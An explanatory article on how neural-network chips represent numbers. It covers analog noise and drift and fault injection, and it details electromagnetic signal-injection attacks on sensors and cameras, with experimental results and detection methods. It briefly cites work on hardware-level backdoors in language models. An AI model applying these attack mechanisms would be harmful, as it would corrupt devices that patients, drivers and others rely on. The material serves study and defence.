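# Signal attacks, noise and faults in neural-network hardware, and how their effect on outputs is tested

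## How neural-network chips carry numbers as signals, and how the signals are disturbed

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a recording of brain activity, into an answer by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. Training fixes some of these numbers, the weights. The network computes the others, the activations, for each input and passes them from layer to layer. A chip has to represent each number as a physical quantity (a voltage, a current, the length of a pulse, a packet of charge or, in a few machines, the brightness of light), and anything that changes that quantity changes the number. These changes usually don't affect the answer, but sometimes they make it wrong, and the people who rely on the chip may get no sign of the error.

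Accelerators are chips, or parts of chips, that do this arithmetic quickly. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) lists several kinds, including graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips whose circuits the owner can rewire after purchase (field-programmable gate arrays, or FPGAs), and analog designs that compute inside the memory. Nearly all accelerators in use are digital, but companies are bringing analog ones to market. TetraMem has finished designing a chip that stores up to 64 million weights in resistive memory cells and computes in those same cells, according to *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026). EnCharge offers an analog accelerator on a small plug-in card, with a target of 200 trillion operations a second on 8.25 watts, according to *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026).

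### From the sensor to the decision

In a wearable device that detects epileptic seizures, electrodes on the scalp pick up a voltage of tens of microvolts. At this point, the voltage is proportional to the number it represents. An amplifier enlarges the voltage, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) then samples it many times a second. Each time, the ADC briefly holds the voltage steady, compares it with a series of reference levels and outputs the closest level as a binary number.

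From here on, the number is represented in bits. On a wire or in a logic gate, a bit is a voltage, high for 1 and low for 0. In the main memory, usually DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), it is a charge in a tiny cell. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a primer on fault attacks, that the charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every cell at regular intervals, and a cell that leaks too fast loses its bit before the refresh. The processor fetches the weights from memory, combines them with the samples layer by layer and produces a single score. Software compares the score with a threshold, and the device sounds an alarm if the score is higher.

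In an analog processor, a converter turns each binary activation into a voltage or a pulse, the analog circuit computes the sum, and a second converter turns the result back into bits. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes an "ADC wall", where conversion takes more energy and chip area than the analog computation it serves. Keeping the activations analog until the last layer avoids the conversions between layers, but each layer's errors then pass into the next.

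The earliest part of the signal path is the hardest to protect. Cryptography can prove that bits arrived as the sender sent them, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) point out in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* that no such proof exists for the measurement itself or for the analog wire between a sensor and its converter. The converter digitizes whatever voltage is on that wire.

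### One multiplication, done two ways

Most of the computation in a network layer is the operation y = Wx, where x is the list of inputs and W is a table of weights. Each output in y is a sum of products, such as y₁ = W₁₁x₁ + W₁₂x₂ + W₁₃x₃ + ….

A digital chip represents numbers as stored bits. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, a TPU first loads the weights from memory into a grid of multiply-accumulators, circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. The grid is 256 by 256 in recent versions. The chip then feeds the inputs through the grid, and each circuit passes its total to the next, so nothing goes back to memory until the whole sum is ready. The inputs are 16-bit numbers and the totals are 32-bit. With weights of 10, 20, 5 and 15 and inputs of 1, 2, 1 and 2, the total is 10 + 40 + 5 + 30 = 85.

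A crossbar gets the same sum out of the physics of a circuit. It is a grid of wires with a resistive memory cell at every crossing, and each cell stores a weight as its conductance, G, a measure of how easily it lets current through. The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law each cell passes a current I = GV, which is the multiplication. By Kirchhoff's law the currents that flow into a column wire add up, which is the addition. Here is one column with four cells:

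| Cell | Conductance (microsiemens) | Input (volts) | Current (microamps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Whole column | | | 8.5 |

The 8.5 microamps represent the same sum as the digital chip's 85, and all the columns of the grid produce their sums at the same time.

*Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Luquin, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM crossbar design with 512 rows and 512 columns. The design encodes the size of each activation in the length of a fixed-voltage pulse, so the result is the current added up over time. To measure this total, the converter at the foot of each column uses oscillators that run faster when they receive more current, and digital counters count the oscillations.

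Weights can be negative and conductances can't, so designers give each weight a pair of cells and subtract one current from the other. Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2024), in *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, give a typical rule:

G± = (G_off + G_on)/2 ± w · (G_on − G_off)/(2 · max|w|)

G_off and G_on are the lowest and highest conductances a cell can reach, and max|w| is the largest weight in the network, ignoring signs. If cells range from 1 to 21 microsiemens, a weight of half the maximum becomes a pair of conductances, 16 and 6 microsiemens, a difference of 10. The same weight with a minus sign swaps the two.

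A small disturbance affects the two methods differently. Suppose the second cell in the table has a conductance of 22 instead of 20. The column then carries 8.9 microamps instead of 8.5, and nothing in the crossbar corrects it. In a digital chip, a slightly low voltage still counts as a 1, and the total stays at exactly 85. But if the disturbance is large enough to flip a bit, the size of the error depends on which bit flips. As an 8-bit number, 20 is 00010100. Flipping the last bit changes the weight to 21 and raises the total only slightly, to 87, while flipping the first bit changes the weight to 148 and the total to 341. Liu and colleagues mention an election computer that counted 4,096 votes too many, which is 2 to the power of 12, the value of a single bit. They attribute the error to a cosmic ray.

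### Noise, parasitics, faults and attacks

The disturbed result can be written as y′ = (W + ΔW)(x + Δx) + e, where ΔW is the error in the stored weights, Δx is the error in the inputs as they arrive, and e is any error introduced during the sum or its readout. The formula shows where a disturbance enters but not what causes it, and the cause matters a great deal when designing a test.

Noise is random, unintended variation. Two readings of the same memory cell give slightly different currents, and Luquin and colleagues could only describe this read noise with a probability distribution fitted to measurements. Parasitics are the unwanted resistances, capacitances and couplings of real wires and devices, and they are not random. The voltage lost along a wire because of its resistance (IR drop) depends on all the inputs and weights, but the same input on the same chip produces the same error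 each time, so Luquin and colleagues could calculate it in advance.

Engineers often use "noise" for both, and also for the small differences between neighbouring cells that are fixed when the chip is made. *RACE-AIMC* (2026), a study of when to trust an analog chip with a given input, therefore simulates chips that keep their own pattern of errors from one inference to the next. Drawing fresh errors every time would make the chip look better than it is, because fresh errors, unlike fixed ones, average out over many runs. According to Ulmann and colleagues, these fixed differences also mean that a network moved from one analog chip to another needs at least some retraining on the new chip, and possibly more later as the stored conductances drift.

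A fault is a wrong value or a wrong step in the hardware, and it does not always cause harm. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) gives the example of an AND gate with one input stuck at 0. The fault is always present, but because an AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, the output is wrong only when both should be 1. The system fails only if something later depends on that output.

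Permanent faults come from manufacturing defects, wear or design mistakes. Transient faults come from energetic particles, such as neutrons from cosmic rays, which leave a charge in the silicon that can flip a bit without damaging the chip. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and reports that operators of large data centers find defects in roughly one device in a thousand that cause silent data corruption, meaning wrong results with no error message.

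The names "permanent" and "transient" are a bit misleading. A permanent fault can produce errors that come and go. Vavelidou and colleagues analyzed 100 defective servers, and only one gave wrong results when they tested single instructions in isolation. The rest did so only when running longer sequences, up to whole programs. A transient fault can also leave a lasting error, because a flipped bit stays flipped until something overwrites it.

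Memon, Graczyk and colleagues reported a possible example in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026). They exposed an accelerator to a proton beam, as a stand-in for radiation in space, while it repeatedly classified ten photographs. In one block of 100 answers, the first 61 were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", though none of the photographs showed a bird. The accelerator kept answering at its usual pace, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. The wrong answers continued until a scheduled reload of the chip ended the block. The researchers could not tell which component the protons had disturbed.

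Attackers can also inject faults deliberately, using the same physical effects that cause accidental ones. *AFarePart* (2025), for instance, covers particle strikes, voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses with a single fault model. Networks tolerate small random errors fairly well, so an attacker who wants to do real damage usually has to work out which faults matter, as Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) explain in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*. In *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, Lyngaas (2026) reported on an attack of this kind against the hardware that runs major AI models.

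Attackers can inject a signal or a fault. Signal injection adds a false signal to a sensor, wire or converter, and the rest of the chip processes that signal correctly. In one example from Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, radio waves change what a microphone records. They exclude holding a flame to a temperature sensor, because the sensor really is hot. Fault injection makes the hardware itself take a wrong step or hold a wrong value.

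Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. They differ from hardware disturbances because the chip carries the altered data correctly, W stays intact, and the attack would also work on a perfect chip. Both problems can occur together. Joksas and colleagues simulated crossbars with 10% or 20% of their cells stuck at the lowest conductance and tested them on adversarial pictures of clothing. Without an attack, more stuck cells meant lower accuracy. This gap in accuracy closed as the attack grew stronger, perhaps because the attack was designed for a chip without faults.

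### What an attacker can reach

The attacks that need the least access require only that the attacker be near the device. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen assume an attacker who can't touch the device but can send radio waves, sound or light at it. In 2019, they knew of such attacks only from laboratories.

An attacker who holds the device can do much more. Disturbing the supply voltage or the clock (the regular pulse that times every step) is cheap but affects the whole chip, according to Liu and colleagues, while a laser can hit a single bit but requires opening the chip's package. Memory on a separate chip and the wires leading to it are also exposed. Lee and colleagues note that some security analyses treat memory in the same package as the processor as trusted, because there are no outside wires to tap.

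An attacker can also work remotely. Cloud companies rent out parts of the same hardware to several customers, and Lee and colleagues describe attacks in which one customer's circuit on a shared FPGA disturbs the power supply to another customer's circuit. Rowhammer needs only software, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows. *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a version that worked on a workstation GPU despite its error-correcting memory.

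Attacks can also come from the supply chain, since chip designers buy circuit blocks from other firms and send the finished design to an outside factory, and either could tamper with it. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) considers a multiplier altered to wear out early, so that it passes the final test but later starts making errors. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) considers a stronger attacker, a supplier who builds an accelerator for one particular language model and so has both the weights and the hardware. This supplier can alter both so that neither looks suspicious when inspected alone.

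### Counting right and wrong answers

A change of 0.4 microamps means nothing to a patient. What counts is whether the seizure detector still raises the alarm at the right times. Each of its answers falls under one of four counts: true positives (a seizure, and an alarm), false negatives (a seizure, but no alarm), false positives (an alarm without a seizure) and true negatives (neither). Suppose the detector goes through 1,000 recordings, 20 of which contain a seizure:

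| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No seizure | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Three measures follow from these counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of seizures that the detector finds: true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 18/20 = 90%.
- Specificity is the share of seizure-free recordings that it leaves alone: true negatives / (true negatives + false positives) = 931/980 = 95%.
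- Accuracy is the share of all recordings that it gets right: (true positives + true negatives) / all recordings = 949/1,000 = 94.9%.

Testers measure the effect of a disturbance by running the same recordings with and without it and comparing the counts. Many disturbances leave the counts unchanged because they move the score without pushing it across the threshold. A fault that left the detector stuck on "no seizure", as the chip in the proton beam stuck on "bird", would reduce sensitivity to zero but raise accuracy to 98%.

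## Interference injected at sensors and converters

A radio wave induces a small voltage in any metal it passes, including the wire between a sensor and its converter. This voltage adds to the sensor's own. In a review of more than 80 studies, Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks*, write the sum as

V(t) = V_true(t) + T(V_adv(t))

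V_true is the sensor's voltage, V_adv is the signal the attacker transmits, and T stands for everything that changes that signal on the way, such as distance, angle and the device's casing.

A cable or circuit trace works best as an antenna at frequencies that suit its length, which are very high for short wires. Most sensor signals have low frequencies. The waves in a brain recording, for example, are mostly below 100 Hz, and a few centimetres of wire pick up almost nothing at those frequencies. So the attacker usually has to send a high-frequency signal and rely on the victim's circuit to convert it to a low-frequency one, through either rectification or aliasing.

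### Rectification

An ideal amplifier multiplies its input by a constant. A real one also adds a little of the input's square, so that v_out = a₁v + a₂v² + …. If the input is a tone of amplitude A, v = A sin(ωt), the squared term becomes

a₂A² sin²(ωt) = a₂A²/2 − (a₂A²/2) cos(2ωt)

The cosine has a higher frequency than the original tone, and later stages tend to weaken it. But a₂A²/2 is a constant voltage that the sensor did not produce. Suppose an amplifier has a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.1 per volt, and the interference arrives with an amplitude of 20 millivolts. The offset is then 0.1 × 0.02² / 2 volts, or 20 microvolts, about the size of a brain wave measured at the scalp. If the attacker strengthens and weakens the tone ten times a second, the offset rises and falls with it, and the recording contains a 10 Hz wave that did not come from the brain. A simple AM radio recovers speech in much the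 same way.

The diodes that protect a converter from static electricity can also rectify an interfering signal. They clip voltages outside the permitted range, and if they clip one side of the wave more than the other, the wave no longer averages to zero.

The offset grows with the square of the interference's amplitude, so doubling the amplitude quadruples the offset. Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen (2019), in *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks*, measured roughly this relationship in a smartphone's microphone circuit. They also sent spoken commands into the phone's headphone socket on high-frequency signals. The phone responded to "OK Google" every time, and it carried out the whole command at 23 of the 26 frequencies they tried. The injected speech was often distorted, but it could still work because speech recognition has to handle poor audio.

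### Aliasing

Aliasing comes from the sampling itself. A converter that samples f_s times a second can represent only frequencies up to f_s/2, and it records a faster tone as a slower one:

f_alias = |f_in − N × f_s|

where N is the whole number that brings the result below f_s/2. Take a converter that samples a brain recording 1,000 times a second, and a tone of 100.01 kHz. With N = 100, the alias is |100,010 − 100,000| = 10 Hz. Between one sample and the next, the tone completes 100.01 cycles. The converter has no record of the 100 full cycles, only of the extra hundredth, so each sample catches the tone a hundredth of a cycle further along. After 100 samples, a tenth of a second, the samples have traced one complete wave. That is 10 Hz, well inside the band of a brain recording, and nothing in the stored numbers distinguishes it from a real 10 Hz rhythm.

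The effects of nonlinear parts and sampling can combine. Giechaskiel and colleagues used a high-frequency signal whose strength varied at 10 Hz to test a slow converter that takes 19.79 samples a second. The strongest component in the output was at 0.21 Hz. Nonlinear parts had doubled the 10 Hz to 20 Hz, and sampling had then turned 20 Hz into 20 − 19.79 = 0.21 Hz.

### What a filter stops

An anti-aliasing filter sits in front of the converter and weakens frequencies above half the sampling rate. The simplest kind, a resistor and a capacitor, passes a fraction 1/√(1 + (f/f_c)²) of the amplitude of a tone at frequency f, where f_c is the filter's cutoff. A cutoff of 100 Hz reduces the 100.01 kHz tone to about a thousandth of its amplitude. Two properly separated stages in series reduce it to about a millionth.

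Every converter already contains such a filter, because the circuit that holds the voltage steady during a measurement is itself a resistor and a capacitor. But its cutoff is often far too high to help, so designers add a separate filter. For example, one converter tested by Giechaskiel and colleagues takes at most 40,000 samples a second but has a cutoff of 2.7 million Hz.

Even a separate filter can fail. If an amplifier or diode ahead of it has already rectified the interference, the false signal reaches the filter as a slow wave and passes through. Interference can also enter on the short stretch of wire behind the filter. And because real capacitors have some parasitic inductance, they stop behaving like capacitors at frequencies far above those the designer planned for, and the filter may let through more than the formula predicts.

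Giechaskiel and colleagues connected a signal generator directly to six converters from four manufacturers, covering all the main types. All six turned signals several times above the cutoff frequency of their built-in filters into low-frequency ones. Three did so cleanly only after careful tuning, which a remote attacker may not be able to do. Because the tests were mostly wired, they measure how a converter responds to interference that has already reached it, not how hard it is to get the interference there.

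### Corrupted camera images

Researchers have measured the effect of sensor interference on neural networks best for cameras. Most cameras have CMOS sensors, which digitize each pixel on the sensor chip and send the picture down a cable row by row. Interference on that cable can push a voltage across the threshold between 0 and 1. The receiver detects the error using a checksum sent with each row (a short number calculated from the row's bits). In many commercial products, it then discards the damaged row and moves the next one up.

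This repair distorts the colours. Each pixel measures only one colour, and the rows alternate between green-red and blue-green. Once a row is missing, the processor reads the blue values below it as green and the green values as red. The error continues down the image until the receiver drops another row, which realigns the pattern, and it leaves a purple strip across the image. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) first described this attack in *GlitchHiker*.

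Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, took the attack outdoors. From a bridge over a road they took 94 pairs of photographs, one of each pair under attack, and added 85 pairs from the GlitchHiker experiments. They scored three object detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many of the real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, and averages the result over the types of object. A perfect score is 100%. Off the shelf, the detectors did badly even on the clean pictures, with 16% to 32%, so the researchers trained them further on clean pictures from the two sets. After that, the attack had these effects:

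- YOLOv8, a fast detector that processes the image in a single pass, fell from 68% to 31% on one set and from 82% to 37% on the other.
- Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, fell from 68% to 51% and from 70% to 43%.
- Co-DETR, built on the transformer design that language models also use, barely moved, from 90% to 88% and from 89% to 88%.

YOLOv8 sometimes took the strips for trucks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Co-DETR's transformer design may protect it, but that explanation looks doubtful. They seem to have tested the models on the same scenes they used for the extra training, so Co-DETR may have partly memorized their contents. In later simulations by some of the same researchers, DETR, a related transformer model, lost half of its score, while YOLOv8 lost a fifth.

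In 2025 the group reported a different kind of damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, produced semi-transparent red, green and blue bands over the picture, with no lost rows. They think the interference acts on the pixels themselves, before digitization, though they haven't worked out how. If they are right, a checksum would be no use, because the sensor would calculate it from values that were already false. They photographed 93 street scenes from a screen and tested six detectors. Recall in this table is another name for sensitivity:

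| Detector | Recall, no attack | Recall, attack | mAP, no attack | mAP, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 72% | 51% | 78% | 63% |
| YOLOv8 | 75% | 56% | 80% | 68% |
| YOLOv10 | 77% | 61% | 82% | 67% |
| YOLO11 | 71% | 55% | 77% | 65% |
| Faster R-CNN | 74% | 74% | 83% | 79% |
| DETR | 75% | 70% | 72% | 66% |

The attack made the four YOLO models miss many more objects but had little effect on the other two. For YOLOv8, the share of detections that were correct rose from 74% to 81%, so a tester who looked only at false detections would have concluded that the attack improved the model.

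Attackers have finer control over cameras with CCD sensors, an older type still common in medicine and industry. These sensors send each pixel as an analog voltage along a fairly long path to the converter, so aliasing applies directly. In a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, an alias of 300 Hz puts ten pairs of light and dark stripes across each picture, and an alias of 0 Hz changes the brightness of the whole picture. In *GhostShot*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the signal from pixel to pixel to inject colour images of their choice into 15 commercial cameras. The false images made computer vision systems report fires and cancers that weren't there.

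### Are simulated attacks good enough for testing?

In *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) simulate attacks by deleting rows from a clean picture and reproducing the colour errors that would result in a camera. Simulating one picture takes about half a second, while capturing a real one takes about 96 seconds and requires radio equipment. They call the simulated pictures "statistically indistinguishable" from real attacks. If this holds, anyone can test a vision system against these attacks without a transmitter.

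The researchers made real attack pictures from 100 photographs, worked out which rows each attack had removed, and deleted the same rows in the simulation. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the finished simulated pictures scored 0.80 against the real ones. Two clean photographs of the same scene scored 0.87, and simulations with randomly chosen rows scored 0.67. The simulated pictures are therefore close to the real ones but distinguishable from them.

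Zhang and colleagues ran about a dozen object detectors on both kinds of picture and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups of scores (the p-values were 0.094 or higher, and the usual threshold for significance is below 0.05). But a test on so few scores can easily miss a real difference, especially when the detectors differ a lot among themselves. The researchers also compared the scores as two separate groups, although each detector had seen both versions of the same pictures. Comparing each detector's scores on the two versions would have been a stricter test. To support a claim of equivalence, they would have had to set in advance how large a difference matters, and then show that the real one is smaller.

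Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, also found no significant difference, using a slightly different simulation that swaps colours within the strips. Their result is limited as independent evidence because they compared the simulation with real attack pictures from the same group. Youqian Zhang of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University is an author of both simulation studies and of the bridge and rainbow studies.

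A more basic limit is that both simulations took the position of the damage from real attacks. They show that a computer can reproduce the strips once someone knows where they are, but they can't predict how many rows an attacker with a given transmitter would knock out, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Neither simulation includes the rainbow bands.

Simulation is still useful for comparing systems under the same damage. Liao and colleagues applied it to about 10,000 driving photographs. In clear weather, one model's mAP for finding road users and other traffic objects fell from 76% without strips to 65% with up to 6 strips, 44% with 7 to 12 and 25% with 13 to 20. On highways it fell as low as 21%. The model's score for marking the drivable part of the road fell much less, from 91% to 79%. Zhang and colleagues also trained DETR on simulated pictures, which raised its mAP under attack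 from 25% to 36%, compared with 51% on clean pictures. The test pictures were simulated too, and nobody has shown that the gain carries over to real attacks.

### A robot's sense of touch

In *Phantom Force*, Kong, Zhang and Chau (2026) tested a fingertip sensor for robots that handle objects. The sensor uses the Hall effect, in which a magnetic field produces a voltage in a conductor. They pressed known weights onto the fingertip and trained a classifier to identify each weight from the sensor's readings. Without interference, the classifier's precision and recall were both 95%. With interference, it never identified the right weight, so both fell to zero.

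That is worse than guessing because the measured force was on average 9.2 times the true force, far outside anything in the training data. The standard deviation was 8.9, so the attackers could disrupt the reading but had not shown that they could set it to a chosen value. Jiang, Long and colleagues treat disruption and control as separate goals, and control requires much better timing and much more knowledge of the device.

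Kong and colleagues also simulated a robot arm holding an object with a force of 35 newtons. The simulated attack made the force reading drop to almost zero, and they argue that a robot would then grip harder and might crush the object. But their physical experiment mostly pushed the reading up. A robot responding to that would loosen its grip and could drop something dangerous. The crushing scenario depends on a kind of control over the reading that the experiment didn't demonstrate.

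### Distance and power

In the fingertip experiment, the probe was less than 1 cm from the sensor. In the camera experiments, which used amplifiers of around 3 watts, it was about 2 cm from the cable on the bridge and about 5 cm away for the rainbow bands. Kong and colleagues leave range and power to future work.

As a rule, doubling the distance takes four times the power. Going from 2 cm to 2 m multiplies the distance by 100 and the power by 10,000, which would turn 3 watts into 30 kilowatts. This is a rough estimate, because the field falls off faster very close to a probe, which increases the power needed at 2 m, while a directional antenna reduces it. Still, it suggests that results from a few centimetres are weak evidence of what an attacker could do from across the street.

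Other sensors have proved easier to reach. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen collected the distances from earlier experiments:

- Researchers shifted the readings of temperature sensors by at least half a degree from up to 6 m away, with about 3 watts.
- Voice commands to a phone with a headset plugged in took 40 watts at 2 m and 200 watts at 4 m.
- When the false signal travelled along the power wiring to a charging phone, half a watt was enough at 10 m.
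- False heartbeats reached the leads of heart monitors and implants from 1.67 m in open air, but from less than 10 cm when salt water stood in for the human body.

The heart leads are probably the best guide to how interference would affect the seizure detector, which also has long wires and a very weak signal. The salt water result gives little reassurance about the detector, because its electrodes sit outside the body.

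According to Liao and colleagues, the GlitchHiker researchers showed that a device the size of a credit card could be placed near a car's camera and triggered while the car is in use. The short-range results are therefore realistic for an attacker who can reach the target once and leave a device behind. Jiang, Long and colleagues found that studies often neglect feasibility, and they note that the immunity tests most electronic products have to pass have not stopped deliberate interference.

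### Detecting an injected signal

One way to detect injection is to switch the sensor off at moments the attacker can't predict. Any signal still on the wire must then come from somewhere else. Another way is to add a dummy circuit that picks up only interference. A dummy circuit works for simple sensors, but a matching copy of a sensor with millions of pixels is hard to build.

*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses the covered pixels along the edge of many camera sensors. An opaque cover blocks light from these pixels, and the camera uses them as a reference for black, so their values should hardly vary, whatever the scene. The detector calculates their standard deviation in each frame and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. The standard deviation averaged 1.5 without an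 attack and 40 with one.

On the main sensor tested, the detector flagged 97.3% of attacked frames and 2.7% of clean ones. The researchers set the detection threshold so that the detector missed attacked frames at the same rate as it flagged clean ones. On three other sensors, this error rate was 0.9%, 1.2% and 4.2%. The detector takes 0.000135 seconds to check a frame on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. A neural network trained for the same job was nearly perfect but needed 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, too slow for a camera that takes 30 frames a second.

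At that frame rate, a false-positive rate of 2.7% means almost 50 false alarms a minute, so a usable system would have to wait for several suspicious frames before raising an alarm. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attacker's chance of going undetected for 30 frames in a row is 0.027³⁰, which is practically zero. But this assumes that detection in each frame is independent of the others. A steady attack that goes unnoticed in one frame will probably go unnoticed in the next, and in their measurements some frequencies disturbed the black pixels much less than others but still put strips in the picture.

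The covered pixels in these experiments were also ordinary pixels under opaque material, because manufacturers don't usually give users access to the built-in covered ones. Using the method in products would require the manufacturers' cooperation.

In brain recordings, which have no black pixels, the timing of the waves may serve as a substitute. Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma used radio to inject false brain waves into a brain-computer interface, and found that unusual shifts in the waves' timing could reveal the interference.

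## Noise, drift and wire resistance in analog accelerators

An analog chip makes errors even when nobody interferes with it. Its cells never hold exactly the right conductance, its wires have resistance, and its converters round the result. Some of these errors are random, and others depend on the weights and inputs.

| Imperfection | What happens | Random or determined? | Error at the next reading |
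|---|---|---|---|
| Programming noise | A cell misses its target conductance | Random | The same |
| Device variation | Cells of the same design differ | Random | The same |
| Stuck cell | A cell can't leave its highest or lowest conductance | Random location | The same |
| Read noise | The current fluctuates | Random | A new one |
| Drift | The conductance changes over hours and days | Predictable on average, random for each cell | Slightly larger |
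| IR drop | The wires use up part of the voltage | Determined by weights and inputs | The same for the same input |
| ADC rounding | The converter outputs the nearest level | Determined by the current | The same for the same current |

Researchers usually measure these errors on individual cells or circuits, then simulate a whole network with errors of the same kind. The network accuracies they report are therefore simulated, even when the noise model is based on measurements.

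### Programming noise and read noise

Many analog chips store weights in phase-change memory (PCM). Its cells contain a material that conducts well where it is crystalline and badly where it is amorphous, and it is hard to get the mix exactly right. Tegin, Ali and Duman (2025), in *Over-the-Air Multi-Sensor Inference with Neural Networks Using Memristor-Based Analog Computing*, simulate PCM with a noise model that earlier researchers based on measurements of real cells. A cell with the target conductance g ends up with

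g_prog = g + N(0, σ), where σ = −1.1731g² + 1.9650g + 0.2635

N(0, σ) is a random number drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In the formula for σ, g is a fraction of the largest possible conductance, and σ is in microsiemens. If the largest conductance is 25 microsiemens, the standard deviation is about 1.1 microsiemens (5%) for a cell meant to hold 20, and about 0.6 (12%) for a cell meant to hold 5. The relative error is therefore larger for small weights.

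Within a column, random errors partly cancel. The four cells of the crossbar example pass 1.0, 4.0, 0.5 and 3.0 microamps, 8.5 in total. If each current has an independent random error of 10%, the standard deviation of the total is

√(0.1² + 0.4² + 0.05² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.51 microamps

or 6% of the total. If all four currents were 10% too low, the column would lose 0.85 microamps. The PCM formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.32 microamps for the same column. Real networks benefit less from this cancellation because they also have negative weights. Positive and negative currents can add up to almost nothing while their errors keep accumulating.

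Read noise comes on top. In the model that Tegin and colleagues use, its standard deviation is

σ_read = g(t) × Q × √(log((t + t_c)/(2t_read)))

Here t is the time of the reading, t_c is the time of programming and t_read is how long one reading takes. Q is 0.0088/g^0.65, with an upper limit of 0.2, so it is about 0.9% for a cell at full conductance and 3.9% at a tenth of full conductance. The square root grows very slowly with time.

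Luquin and colleagues measured the read noise of 16,384 real PCM cells and found the same pattern, with high-conductance cells fluctuating more in absolute terms but less in proportion to their current. They sampled each cell about every 3 microseconds, but the chip they were modelling finishes a reading in 127 nanoseconds, so they had to extrapolate the noise to much shorter times. Their model leaves out the sudden jumps in conductance that some of the measured cells showed, because these matter only over longer periods.

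### Drift

After programming, a PCM cell slowly loses conductance as its amorphous part settles into a more stable structure. The usual formula is

g(t) = g(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−v)

where t₀ is a reference time soon after programming and v is the drift exponent. In the model that Tegin and colleagues use, v averages about 0.05 for most cells and up to 0.1 for the weakest. With v = 0.05, the conductance falls to 1,440^(−0.05), or about 70%, between one minute and one day after programming. The column that carried 8.5 microamps now carries 5.9. Losing the next 30% takes another 1,440 days, or almost four years. In a seizure detector built from such cells, a score that shrinks while the alarm threshold stays the same could mean missed seizures.

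A uniform loss is easy to correct. Multiplying the output by 1.44 turns 5.9 back into 8.5, and the chip can find this factor by processing a known input. But the drift exponent varies from cell to cell, so no single factor corrects every cell. If the second cell has an exponent of 0.04 and the fourth has 0.06, then after rescaling, an input that activates only the second cell gives 4.3 microamps instead of 4.0, and one that activates only the fourth gives 2.8 instead of 3.0. Rescaling also amplifies any noise already in the output.

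In some kinds of memory, the current drifts upwards over time. Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, studied floating-gate cells, transistors that store a weight as trapped charge. In their cells, made in a standard 65-nanometre process, the current rises as the charge leaks away. They programmed cells to currents between 0.4 and 80 nanoamps, left them at room temperature, and measured them again after 10, 30 and 60 days. They used these measurements to model the average change and the scatter around it, then simulated two image classifiers whose weights changed in the same way: VGG-10, which sorts small photographs into 10 categories, and WideResNet, which sorts them into 100.

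They tried two corrections. One adjusts the voltage used for reading, which cancels most of the average change in current. The other, called batch-normalization recalibration, runs a set of examples through the network and updates the means and variances it uses to normalize each layer's output. The simulated accuracies were:

| | VGG-10, recalibration only | VGG-10, both corrections | WideResNet, recalibration only | WideResNet, both corrections |
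|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.7% | 93.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| 10 days | 91.3% | 92.5% | 77.4% | 80.3% |
| 30 days | 86.9% | 92.2% | 70.8% | 79.6% |
| 60 days | 59.6% | 91.4% | 45.9% | 78.3% |

Adjusting the voltage recovered over 30 points at 60 days, so the average change caused most of the drop. Recalibration can correct the shift that random errors cause in a layer's overall output, but not the errors of single cells, so Brazzini and colleagues seem to overstate its effect when they credit it with compensating for the random part. The uncorrected cell errors probably explain part of the remaining gap of 2 to 4 points. Heat from the surroundings or from an attacker usually speeds up the loss of charge, so these results may not hold for a chip in a hot place.

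### Stuck cells and device variation

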